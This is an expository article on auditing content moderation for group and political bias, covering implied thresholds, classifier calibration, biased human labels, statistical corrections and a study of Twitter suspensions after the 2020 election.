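The method has two advantages over the tests available to outsiders. It uses only marginal cases, so blatant violations and plainly harmless posts don't affect it. It also needs no assumption about the shape of the risk distributions, except that a straight line describes the small stretch around the cut-off. But it requires labels for posts just below the cut-off, which the platform left up, so reviewing a sample of removals, as in an outcome test, is not enough.

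The platform could give both groups an implied threshold of 80% by raising A's cut-off to 0.9. Bakalar and colleagues would rather find out why the same score means different things for the two groups. The model may have had too few examples of A's posts or may lack a feature that would distinguish A's jokes from A's threats, and raising the cut-off would not fix either problem.

### Do human labellers apply the same threshold?

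When people judge posts, the platform has no score to look up, so Bakalar and colleagues borrow *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have applied to tasks such as reading radar and diagnosing disease. The theory assumes that a labeller forms an impression, called the signal, of how strongly a post seems to break the rule, and reports a violation if the signal exceeds the labeller's own criterion. The signals from permitted posts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those from violating posts follow an identical curve shifted to the right by a distance d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The larger d′ is, the more easily the labeller can tell the two kinds of post apart.

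The method needs a ground truth. For a sample of posts, including some that labellers approved, an expert in the written policy decides which ones really violate it. The platform can then calculate, for each group, the sample's violation rate v, the labellers' false positive rate, and their miss rate, which is the share of violations they approved. Three steps lead from these to the implied threshold:

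1. The criterion is k = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate). The function Φ⁻¹ finds the point on the standard bell curve that has a given share of the curve below it.
2. The separation is d′ = k − Φ⁻¹(miss rate).
3. The implied threshold is 1 / [1 + ((1 − v) / v) × exp(d′²/2 − k × d′)], which follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose labellers in world one wrongly remove 1% of permitted posts and miss 20% of violations in both groups. Then k is 2.33 and d′ is 3.17 for both. But 10% of A's posts violate the rules and only 5% of B's do, so the implied threshold is 54% for A and 36% for B. By this measure, the labellers are stricter with B, even though their error rates are the same for both groups.

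Yet labellers who did not know who wrote each post could have produced exactly these figures by applying one criterion to everyone. This is because the same signal is weaker evidence of a violation when it comes from a group that violates less often. To equalize the implied thresholds, the labellers would have to find out who wrote each post and require a stronger signal from B.

The answer also depends on the bell curves. In the earlier version of world one with blatant and borderline posts, the enforcer held A and B to the same standard, but signal detection theory would still give 54% and 36%. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent posts that fall into three types (obviously violating, obviously fine and truly ambiguous). They chose it partly because it is simple enough to use on many labelling tasks.

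A low d′ is also hard to interpret. It may mean that a group's posts are difficult to judge, or that labellers rush through them because they don't care about making mistakes with that group. Such carelessness is a form of bias that can exist even when the implied thresholds are equal.

Labellers also differ from one another. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, women wanted more comments removed than men did but did not rate them as more toxic. In signal detection terms, the women had similar signals to the men but a lower criterion for removal. The experts' verdicts are supposed to settle which criterion is right, so the method will miss any bias that the experts share with the labellers.

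### When equal thresholds are not enough

The argument for equal implied thresholds assumes that each kind of error does the same harm in both groups. In an example from Bakalar and colleagues, one group's violating posts are more likely to lead to serious physical or psychological harm, so the platform should remove that group's posts at a lower probability of violation. Harm can also vary within a group. A false claim about voting does more damage if it reaches a million people than if it reaches ten, which could justify a lower threshold for popular accounts of either party. If one party has more of these accounts, its average threshold would then be lower.

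Equal implied thresholds can also conflict with treating identical posts identically, as they did for the labellers in world one. With COMPAS, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept treating otherwise identical men and women differently. They argue that ignoring gender discriminates against women, and note that Wisconsin uses a separate risk tool for each gender. Many people would probably reject the same solution for politics, because a platform could then remove a sentence when one party's supporters post it and leave it up when the other's do.

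*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise in which engineers who find a gap first look for its causes and try to close it with better data or more relevant features. They use group membership only as a last resort, and only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. For a moderation filter, this might mean training it to recognize sarcasm instead of giving it the author's political party as an input.

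Calibrated scores with equal thresholds can hide deliberate discrimination. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* describes a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. He uses prior arrests and other information to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet he detains only the Black defendants who score 40%.

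A platform could do this by accident. If its model recognized violations well in A's posts and badly in B's, many of B's violations would get middling scores and few would reach the cut-off, so most would stay up. The prevalence at the threshold would not reveal the problem. The platform would also have to check how well the scores separate violating from permitted posts within each group, and what information the model uses.

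### Are toxicity classifiers calibrated across groups?

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested this on 200,000 public comments from the Civil Comments dataset, using most to train DistilBERT, a small language model, and 20,000 to test it. The groups were the people mentioned in the comments, not the people who wrote them.

The measure was *expected calibration error*, which sorts comments into bands by score and averages the gap between the scores in each band and the share of its comments that were toxic. The error was 1.3 percentage points over the whole test set. It was higher for comments that mentioned particular groups, from 3.9 points for women to 14.4 for Jewish people. The overall figure mostly reflected comments that mentioned none of the groups, which made up about nine tenths of the test set.

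Some of these gaps are probably overestimates. The test set had only 83 comments that mentioned Jewish people, spread over as many as 15 bands, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier could easily show an error of several points. The error is also an average over all scores, so it does not show whether the classifier was miscalibrated at the threshold, where miscalibration matters most. Prevalence at the threshold would show this, but estimating it would take far more labelled comments about each group.

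Comparisons between training methods are more reliable because they use the same test comments. Surana gave rare groups more weight in training. This made the classifier better at ranking harmless comments about a group below toxic comments in general, but it widened the calibration gap for comments mentioning white people from 7.7 to 23.2 points. Another method, which focuses on whichever group the model handles worst, removed the measurable gaps by making calibration bad for everyone. The error on comments that mentioned no group rose from 1.0 to 11.8 points.

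Adjusting the scores afterwards did not help much either. Rescaling every score by the same factor could not fix errors that differed between groups. Surana also gave groups their own cut-offs, but the gap in error rates only fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments mentioning white people, and it grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims. These cut-offs aimed to equalize error rates rather than implied thresholds, so the result is no evidence against the Facebook method. It does show that changing the cut-off cannot correct a poor score. For example, the classifier gave 0.88 to a harmless comment condemning Nazis in Charlottesville, which is higher than many toxic comments would get.

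Some platforms let software decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments about which the classifier was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate for comments mentioning white people was still 11 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group. The classifier was confident about many of those mistakes, so human reviewers would never have seen them.

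Large language models have a similar problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested several of them on statements that differed only in the group they were about, and some models were less likely to classify a statement as hate speech when it was about women. The models reported about as much confidence in their errors for every group, so changing the confidence threshold would not have closed the gap.

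### What platforms have reported

A good measurement has little effect if the people who approve models define fairness differently. Facebook built its measurements into a tool called Fairness Flow. According to MIT Technology Review's *He got Facebook hooked on AI* (2021), the tool's documentation included a case study on political ideology. If conservatives posted a greater share of misinformation, a fair model should flag a greater share of their posts, and the same applied to liberals. But members of the company's policy team took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher said that the policy team once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson denied any pattern of such behaviour. Many of the incidents in the article happened before Fairness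 Flow existed, but even in 2021 its use was largely optional.

Twitter's 2022 audit, *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, examined a model that kept tweets above a certain score from being recommended to people who did not follow the author. Among the words most associated with false positives were "democrat", "republican", "liberal" and "conservative". Political words may be common in heated tweets, many of which score close to the cut-off, so this association does not show bias against either side. Twitter could have used its scores and labels to estimate the implied threshold for tweets with each party's name, but the audit measured how well the model ranked tweets and left political bias to future work.

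LinkedIn uses a stricter standard than Facebook's for products that allocate opportunities. Quiñonero-Candela, who had led Facebook's team, and his colleagues require groups to have equal outcomes at every score, not just at the cut-off. They found that a feature recommending profiles underrated women, who made more connections than men with the same score. They add that text moderation may need a different definition of fairness.

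The most widely used method of this kind seems to be Meta's. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that corrects scores for many overlapping groups at once. Engineers choose features such as age and country, and the program searches for combinations of them where the scores are too high or too low. It corrects those scores, checks whether the corrections have caused new errors, and repeats until predictions on separate data stop improving. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. In a test on 120 of them, it reduced overall calibration error for 86%.

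Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so the program asks only for features. It will not check for political differences unless someone supplies a feature related to politics. It also calibrates scores to the labels, so it would reproduce any bias in them. The paper mentions content moderation as a use for calibration but does not identify which of Meta's models use it for that.

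Even a platform may not know enough about its users to run these tests. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its American members, all of whom volunteered it. Political leaning is easier to guess from behaviour. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook attached about 200 traits to each profile, including political leaning, and that software estimated some of them. But if the software misclassifies angry users as conservatives, those errors will look like differences between the parties.

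Outsiders need the scores, the labels near the cut-off and the group data to check any of this. None of these reports from Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Meta gives an implied threshold for posts from the left and another for posts from the right.

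## How can anyone know the true violation rates?

Error rates, outcome tests and calibration checks all compare an enforcer's decisions with labels. But people write the labels, and those people may share the bias that an auditor is looking for.

Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and 5% of each group's posts break the rule. Labellers recognize 90% of the violations in both groups, but they often misread A's slang, so they wrongly label 6% of A's permitted posts as violations, compared with 1% of B's. The enforcer learned from these labellers and removes exactly the posts they would label as violations.

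| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 500 | 500 |
| Violations that labellers recognize | 450 | 450 |
| Permitted posts that they label as violations | 570 | 95 |
| All posts labelled as violations | 1,020 | 545 |
| **Apparent violation rate** | **10.2%** | **5.45%** |
| True precision of removals | 44% | 83% |

The enforcer removes 1.9 times as many posts from A as from B, and it is six times as likely to remove a permitted post from A as one from B. The platform can reply that, according to its labels, A breaks the rule 1.9 times as often and the enforcer has perfect precision and detection for both groups. Labelling more posts in the same way would not reveal the disparity in wrongful removals, because the labellers would repeat the same mistakes.

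### Correcting for the labellers' errors

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and worked out a correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the positive results into correct and false ones. For labels, the split is

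apparent rate = true rate × labellers' detection rate + (1 − true rate) × labellers' false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

true rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the invented case, it recovers the right answer for both groups:

A: (0.102 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) = 0.042 / 0.84 = 5%

B: (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0445 / 0.89 = 5%

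The denominator measures how well the labellers tell violating posts from permitted ones. If they labelled both kinds as violations at the same rate, the denominator would be zero, and no correction could recover the true violation rate from their labels.

The auditor needs separate error rates for each group. Using the average false positive rate of 3.5% for both would give violation rates of 7.7% for A and 2.3% for B. A would then appear to break the rule more than three times as often as B, a wider false gap than the 1.9 times found without any correction.

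To estimate the error rates, the auditor needs a *validation sample*, a set of posts whose correct labels are known. The labellers must make errors on these posts at the same rate as on the rest. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, notes that the correction is unbiased only if the test's error rates stay constant. Labellers' error rates may change when slang changes or a platform rewrites its guidelines. Sometimes the formula exposes a mismatch by giving an impossible result. For example, applying A's false positive rate of 6% to B's labels gives B a violation rate of −0.7%.

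A small validation sample can leave the corrected rate very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study having only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. In the invented case, checking 500 of A's permitted posts and 100 of its violating ones would put A's violation rate between about 2.5% and 7.5%. Checking 5,000 permitted posts would narrow the range to about 4% to 6%.

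The correction is less reliable when violations are rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, labellers who catch 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 1% of the rest would label 1.26% of all posts as hateful. A small error in the estimated false positive rate could then create or erase a gap between two groups' corrected rates.

The HIV validation study compared the rapid test with a more accurate laboratory test. In moderation, a label can only be compared with another human judgement, so the estimated violation rates depend on who judges the validation sample. Validation is still an improvement, because a platform can pay several experts to debate a few thousand posts but not millions.

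### How wrong would the labels have to be?

An auditor without a validation sample can use *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how much error it would take to overturn a finding. In the invented case, suppose the auditor trusts the 5% estimate for B and the 90% detection rate, but doesn't know how often labellers mistake A's permitted posts for violations.

| If labellers wrongly label this share of A's permitted posts | A's true violation rate is |
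|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% |
| 3% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 6.1% |
| **6%** | **5.0%** |
| 8% | 2.7% |

The conclusion that A breaks the rule more often holds unless the labellers wrongly mark at least 6% of A's permitted posts as violations. At 6%, 56% of A's labelled violations would be permitted posts, compared with 17% of B's. Independent reviewers could test this by rereading 100 labelled violations from each group.

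In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied this kind of analysis to COMPAS. Its developers and critics had both judged it by rearrests rather than by reoffending, and the gap between rearrest and reoffending may vary by race. For example, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The researchers therefore asked how the results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

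To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that police made no false arrests and caught every Black reoffender. They call these assumptions implausible, but show how to relax them. Let F be the share of white defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk and police did not rearrest, C the share rated low risk and not rearrested, and h the share who secretly reoffended. If COMPAS rated all the hidden offenders high risk, they were not really false positives, and the true false positive rate is

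(F − h) / (F + C − h)

If it rated them all low risk, the rate is

F / (F + C − h)

Suppose 12% of white defendants in the Broward County data reoffended without being recorded, which would make the two races' true reoffending rates equal. The white false positive rate would then be between about 4% and 29%, depending on how many of these hidden offenders had been rated high risk. Even 29% is well below the 45% for Black defendants, so equal reoffending rates would not have made the error rates equal. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of distributing the hidden offenders between high and low ratings, the gaps in error rates would be larger than the recorded ones.

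COMPAS's calibration by race depended much more on the labels. If 20 white offenders were hidden, all with a score of 8, the scores would fail a statistical test of calibration. The researchers chose the score where hidden offenders would do the most damage, and scores can narrowly fail a test without being badly wrong. But when they allowed at most about a tenth of the white offenders at any score to be hidden, 30 hidden offenders were still enough to make the scores fail.

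Label error can also make a fair score look unfair. Using Pennsylvania sentencing data, researchers built a risk score that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If the police had missed 1,001 of 14,553 white reoffenders (6.9%), the score would have passed the fairness test.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces these bounds by computer and warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security". In moderation, assuming no false arrests would mean assuming that labellers never mistake a permitted post for a violation. That would be a serious mistake, because such errors created the gap between A and B.

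### Do labels depend on who writes them?

The best-known evidence that they do concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of tweets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). The tweets had been labelled by crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, the dialect correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

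A classifier trained on these labels wrongly flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in English typical of white users. Yet it agreed with the labels more often for dialect tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because workers had labelled so many of them offensive that guessing "offensive" usually matched the label. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for African American English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar racial gap in classifiers trained on five different datasets.

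These correlations cannot show that the labels were wrong, because the dialect tweets in the collections may have been more offensive. When Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on other tweets, the classifiers flagged those in the dialect more than twice as often, but this gap in enforcement rates is not adjusted for any difference in rule-breaking. In a footnote, the researchers assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect.

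Their experiment is more convincing because it held the tweets constant. New workers rated 1,351 tweets, and the researchers told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in or what race its author probably was. On a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), workers without this information gave an average answer of 0.55 when asked whether a dialect tweet could offend anyone. With either kind of information, the average fell to 0.44. The experiment doesn't show which answer is right. The information may have helped workers understand the tweets better or, as the researchers note, made them afraid of seeming prejudiced.

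*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with correct labels, a classifier can learn to associate a dialect with abuse if the two happen to occur together in its training data.

Labellers' politics also affect their judgements. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. More conservative raters tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.44) and posts in African American English more toxic. A mostly conservative group of labellers would therefore miss more anti-Black abuse and wrongly label more posts in the dialect as toxic. However, the disagreement was one of degree, with white raters scoring the anti-Black posts 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and Black raters scoring them 3.85.

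Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked Democrats, Republicans and independents to rate 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two groups agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Democrats and independents agreed most, but their kappa was only 0.43. On comments about guns, some pairs of groups agreed less than chance would predict. These figures probably exaggerate everyday disagreement, because the researchers deliberately included many comments that classifiers disagreed about.

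The largest of these studies is *Whose Judgments Count?*, published in September 2026. It uses 501,540 ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. About five people rated each comment. The statistical model compares only people who judged the same comment, so differences between the comments cannot explain the results.

Conservatives' odds of wanting a given comment removed were about a third higher than liberals'. They also rated the same comments about 0.2 points more toxic on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who found a comment equally toxic, the political difference in demands for removal almost disappeared, so conservatives seem to have wanted more removals because they saw more toxicity rather than because they tolerated it less.

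The raters agreed very little. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.14. Raters said a comment should be removed in 15.4% of cases and that it depended on the context in another 27.3%. The apparent violation rate is therefore either 15% or 43%, depending on whether a researcher counts the second answer as a violation. Neither figure describes a real platform, because the dataset contains an unusually large share of disputed comments. The raters would probably have agreed more if they had applied a written rule instead of giving their own opinions.

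*Whose Judgments Count?* also simulated moderation by teams drawn from these raters. Teams removed 22.5% of the toxicity perceived by women when 10% of their members were men, but 12% when 90% were men. A platform can therefore change its measured violation rates, and whom it protects, by changing who labels its posts, even if its rules stay the same.

### Which posts get a label at all?

Even reviewers who make no mistakes can produce misleading violation rates if they see a skewed selection of posts. Suppose groups A and B each write 10,000 posts, 5% of each group's posts violate the rule, and reviewers judge only the posts that users report. A has more opponents on the platform, so users report 60% of A's violations but only 30% of B's. The reviewers correctly confirm 300 violations by A and 150 by B. If the platform counts every unreported post as permitted, A appears to break the rule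 twice as often as B.

The Rogan–Gladen correction could fix this if the platform used 60% and 30% as the detection rates. But the platform would have to look for violations among unreported posts to learn those rates.

Reports matter most where a company cannot read its users' messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so it relies partly on users to report false stories, and fact-checkers tend to start with the stories that many people report. In *Chasm in Hegemony*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021) argue that the larger party may therefore get more of the false stories about itself debunked. Their data from Indian political groups in 2018 and 2019 include 62,920 supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and 21,625 opponents. If people on each side were equally likely to see and report a false story that hurt their own side, stories against the ruling party would attract about three times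 as many reports. The opposition would then appear to spread more falsehoods in the fact-checkers' records, even if both sides spread equally many.

Researchers outside a platform may reach the opposite conclusion, because they cannot see posts that the platform has already removed. Suppose an enforcer removes 400 of A's 500 violations and 200 of B's 500 before a researcher downloads what remains. She finds 100 violations among A's 9,600 remaining posts (1.0%) and 300 among B's 9,800 (3.1%). She would conclude that B breaks the rule three times as often as A, while someone using the platform's removal records would conclude that A breaks it twice as often as B. Tonneau and colleagues needed a copy made earlier to study hateful tweets that had since disappeared.

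A platform that uses past enforcement to decide where to look can repeat the same error indefinitely. Suppose it has 1,000 reviews a month and divides them between two groups, A and B, in proportion to the violations reviewers found in each the month before. It starts with 600 reviews for A and 400 for B. If 5% of each group's posts break the rules, reviewers find about 30 violations by A and 20 by B. The platform then gives A 60% of the reviews again, and its records continue to show more violations by A even though both groups break the rules at the same rate.

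Classifiers trained on past removals can do the same. If moderators used to remove A's jokes as threats, the classifier learns to label such jokes as threats, and its removals may become the training labels for the next version. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) add in *Like trainer, like bot?* that even when everybody agrees on the labels, a classifier applies past standards to future speech. A word that a group has since reclaimed would still count as an insult.

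Changing who writes the training labels may not be enough to fix this. Binns and colleagues trained some classifiers on men's judgements of Wikipedia comments and others on women's. Both kinds detected 46–47% of the comments that men considered toxic, but only 42–43% of those that women considered toxic.

### What would a random sample fix?

The best way to estimate violation rates is to label a random sample of everything that users post. A platform could do this in four steps:

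1. It copies a random selection of posts as users submit them, before any filter acts, and keeps the copies even if it later removes the posts.
2. It mixes the two groups' posts and hides the authors' names and the enforcer's decisions from the labellers.
3. Several labellers independently judge each post against the written rule.
4. Experts recheck a random subset of each group's posts, including those that the labellers considered permitted, to estimate the labellers' error rates.

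Such a sample gives every post a known chance of selection, and posts that the enforcer removed count as much as those it left up, so it doesn't matter who reports posts, which posts reviewers usually see or what past classifiers learned. Hiding the enforcer's decisions from labellers also stops them from deferring to those decisions.

The second step, blinding, keeps labellers from judging a post by its author's name, but it may also remove context they need to understand the post. In the 2019 dialect experiment, workers judged African American English more harshly when they had no information about the author. Blinding also can't hide what the wording reveals, such as a dialect or a political slogan. A platform could show the context to half the labellers and hide it from the rest, then report how much the resulting violation rates differ.

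Comparing rates of rare violations requires large samples. At a rate of 0.29%, a sample of 10,000 posts would include about 29 violations. Sampling that many posts from each group is enough to notice if one group violates twice as often as the other, but reliably detecting a relative difference of 25% would take about 100,000 posts from each.

To save work, the platform could label every post that its classifier scores as risky and a random sample of one in every 1,000 of the rest, then count each sampled post 1,000 times. The estimate would still be unbiased, but each violation found in the sample would add 1,000 to the total. If the classifier routinely missed one group's violations, that group's estimate would depend on a handful of posts.

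### Whose labels should an auditor trust?

After drawing a random sample of posts, researchers still have to choose who labels them. Professionals know the rules best and can spend time on difficult cases, but even they disagree. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) needed correct answers to a seemingly simple question, whether a tweet was political. Two experts on their team agreed on about 76% of the first batch and, after discussing their disagreements, about 91% of the next.

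Discussion of this kind makes labels more consistent, but it can also lead two people to adopt the same mistake. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research that found similar biases in expert and crowd labellers. If professional labellers work for the platform, their labels mainly show whether the enforcer follows the platform's own reading of its rules, and critics often object to that reading.

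A politically balanced panel of ordinary people is harder to accuse of partisanship. Balancing the panel takes deliberate effort because crowd workers lean left. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a pilot without political quotas, 66% of the workers were Democrats and 23% were Republicans.

In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) collected 54 ratings for each of 368 news articles, with equal numbers from liberals, conservatives and others. Raters had to search for evidence before they judged an article. Earlier research on the same data found that the average judgement of 16 or more of these raters was as good as the average of three journalists. Liberals and conservatives wanted platforms to act against similar numbers of articles overall, but each side wanted more action against the other side's sources. The shares of liberals and conservatives who wanted an article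 removed correlated at 0.91 for sources with no known leaning, but at only 0.55 for liberal sources.

Averaging the two sides cancels these loyalties only if they are equally strong. It also doesn't remove prejudices that both sides share, such as a dislike of a dialect that few of them speak. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues found a shared error of this sort when crowd workers labelled tweets from Russian accounts posing as Americans. The workers correctly judged whether a tweet was political 83–84% of the time for accounts aimed at conservatives, but only 69–73% for accounts aimed at liberals. The workers' own party made no significant difference to their accuracy, so a balanced panel would probably have had the same gap.

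The study also reports that mixed teams labelled more accurately than most single-party teams when one vote was enough to call a tweet political. Those results are hard to interpret because a team that needs only one vote should detect at least as many political tweets as its members do individually, yet the reported detection rate was almost 70% for individuals and about 40% or less for teams.

An auditor could instead count a post as a violation only if raters from both sides say it is one, so that neither side can dismiss the result as the other's opinion. But this gives each side a veto, and the side that protects its own members more will appear to break the rule less. Suppose 5% of posts from each of two sides, A and B, violate the rule, and raters recognize 90% of the other side's violations. A's raters admit to 50% of their own side's violations, and B's raters admit to 80%. If the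 raters judge independently, both sides agree on 45% of A's violations and 72% of B's. The measured violation rates are then 2.25% for A and 3.6% for B, and the whole difference comes from A's raters admitting to fewer of their own side's violations.

Two groups can also agree about a third and both be wrong. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked people to predict what members of other parties would find offensive. Democrats and independents agreed most closely about what would offend Republicans, but neither group predicted the Republicans' answers well.

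Requiring broad agreement also leaves few violations to examine. In the study by Atreja and colleagues, a majority of the whole panel wanted to remove only 12 of the 368 articles, and more than 70% of raters agreed on only one of those. Nearly everyone condemns the blatant cases, but bias shows mainly in borderline ones, where raters with opposing views disagree.

Professionals, a balanced panel and opposed raters can each err in different ways, so an auditor would do well to have all three label the same random sample. If all three find a higher violation rate for A, A's defenders would have to argue that all the labellers share a prejudice, as labellers might against a dialect. If only the professionals find a higher rate for A, the auditor should publish all the estimates rather than treat the professionals' figure as the true one.

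## Were conservative users sanctioned more because of what they shared?

In the best-known study of Twitter's suspensions, published in *Nature* in October 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues argued that conservatives shared more misinformation than liberals, and that even a neutral policy would therefore have suspended more conservatives. They used a politically balanced panel to judge what users had shared.

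*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) studied 9,000 people randomly selected from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 at least once and half had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

To find out what these people had shared in the month before the election, the researchers selected the 20 highest-volume sites from each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each of the 60 sites was. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Americans rated the sites too. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media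 Suspensions?*, the panel gave fairly high ratings to the *New York Post*, the *Daily Mail* and *The New York Times*, and its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now.

By the panel's ratings, the median Trump user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user. The Trump group also shared more low-quality news when the researchers counted only the Republican panellists' ratings, so it is hard to attribute the result to bias among liberal raters.

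The choice of sites could still affect the result, because the panel rated only the sites on the list. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) quotes *The Washington Post*, which noted that a conservative-skewed list of fake-news sites could produce such a gap by itself. Laypeople may also distrust small sites just because they have never heard of them.

### What would a neutral policy have done?

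The researchers simulated a policy that ignores politics and gives every user the same chance of suspension for each link to a low-quality site. If that chance is q, a user who shares n such links loses the account with probability

P(suspended) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, an opinionated article, quotes the study's finding that, with a 1% chance of suspension per link, the policy would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users. Using the fact-checkers' ratings instead of the panel's gave equivalent findings.

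The ratio depends on how strict the policy is. Suppose every Trump supporter shares 40 low-quality links and every Biden supporter shares 10.

| Chance of suspension per link | Trump supporters suspended | Biden supporters suspended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 33.1% | 9.6% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 87.1% | 40.1% | 2.2 |

Under a lenient policy, the ratio between the two groups' suspension rates is close to the full fourfold difference in behaviour. The ratio is smaller under a strict policy because an account can be suspended only once, however often its user breaks the rules. Real users vary in how many links they share, which probably helps explain why the study's ratio at 1% was lower than the one in this example.

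The simulation supports the study's main claim that a neutral policy against misinformation would have suspended more Trump supporters. But it does not show that Twitter's actual policy was neutral, and Mosleh's summary says that the analyses do not rule out bias by platforms. Techdirt goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the "determining factor" was sharing nonsense rather than ideology.

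The simulated ratio of 2.41 is well below the real ratio of 4.4. If Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 2.41 times that share of the Trump group, it would have suspended 10.8% of the Trump group instead of 19.6%. A neutral policy could still have produced the larger gap. Twitter might have used a lower chance of suspension per link, or a system of strikes, which can magnify differences between groups. The Trump group may also have broken other rules more often. For example, the study estimated that accounts in that group were more likely to be bots. But a policy about twice as likely to suspend a Trump supporter as a Biden supporter for the same link could also have produced a gap of this size.

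A more direct test would compare Trump and Biden supporters who shared equal amounts of low-quality news and were similar in other relevant ways. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart from the study under the heading "Political orientation is not a unique predictor of getting suspended". That means other traits also predicted suspension, but it leaves open whether politics mattered among people who behaved alike.

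### Why did Twitter suspend these accounts?

The researchers knew which accounts Twitter had suspended but not why. Their nine-month study period included the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. David Broniatowski of George Washington University notes in Jackson's article that Twitter afterwards removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and that these accounts disproportionately shared right-wing content. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection* puts the removals across several platforms in the tens of thousands. Some of the Trump group's suspensions may therefore have had little to do with news links.

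Links are also a rough measure of rule-breaking. An unreliable site can publish a true story, and a user may link to a false story to mock it. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of moderation during Russia's war in Ukraine, cites research on Facebook and Twitter that found only about 8–15% of posts linking to Russian propaganda or untrustworthy sources had been removed.

Suspensions often depend on an account's whole record. In a sample from 2022, Tonneau and colleagues found that suspended accounts tended to be newer and to have posted more hateful, adult or scam content elsewhere. A measure based only on news links would miss most of this.

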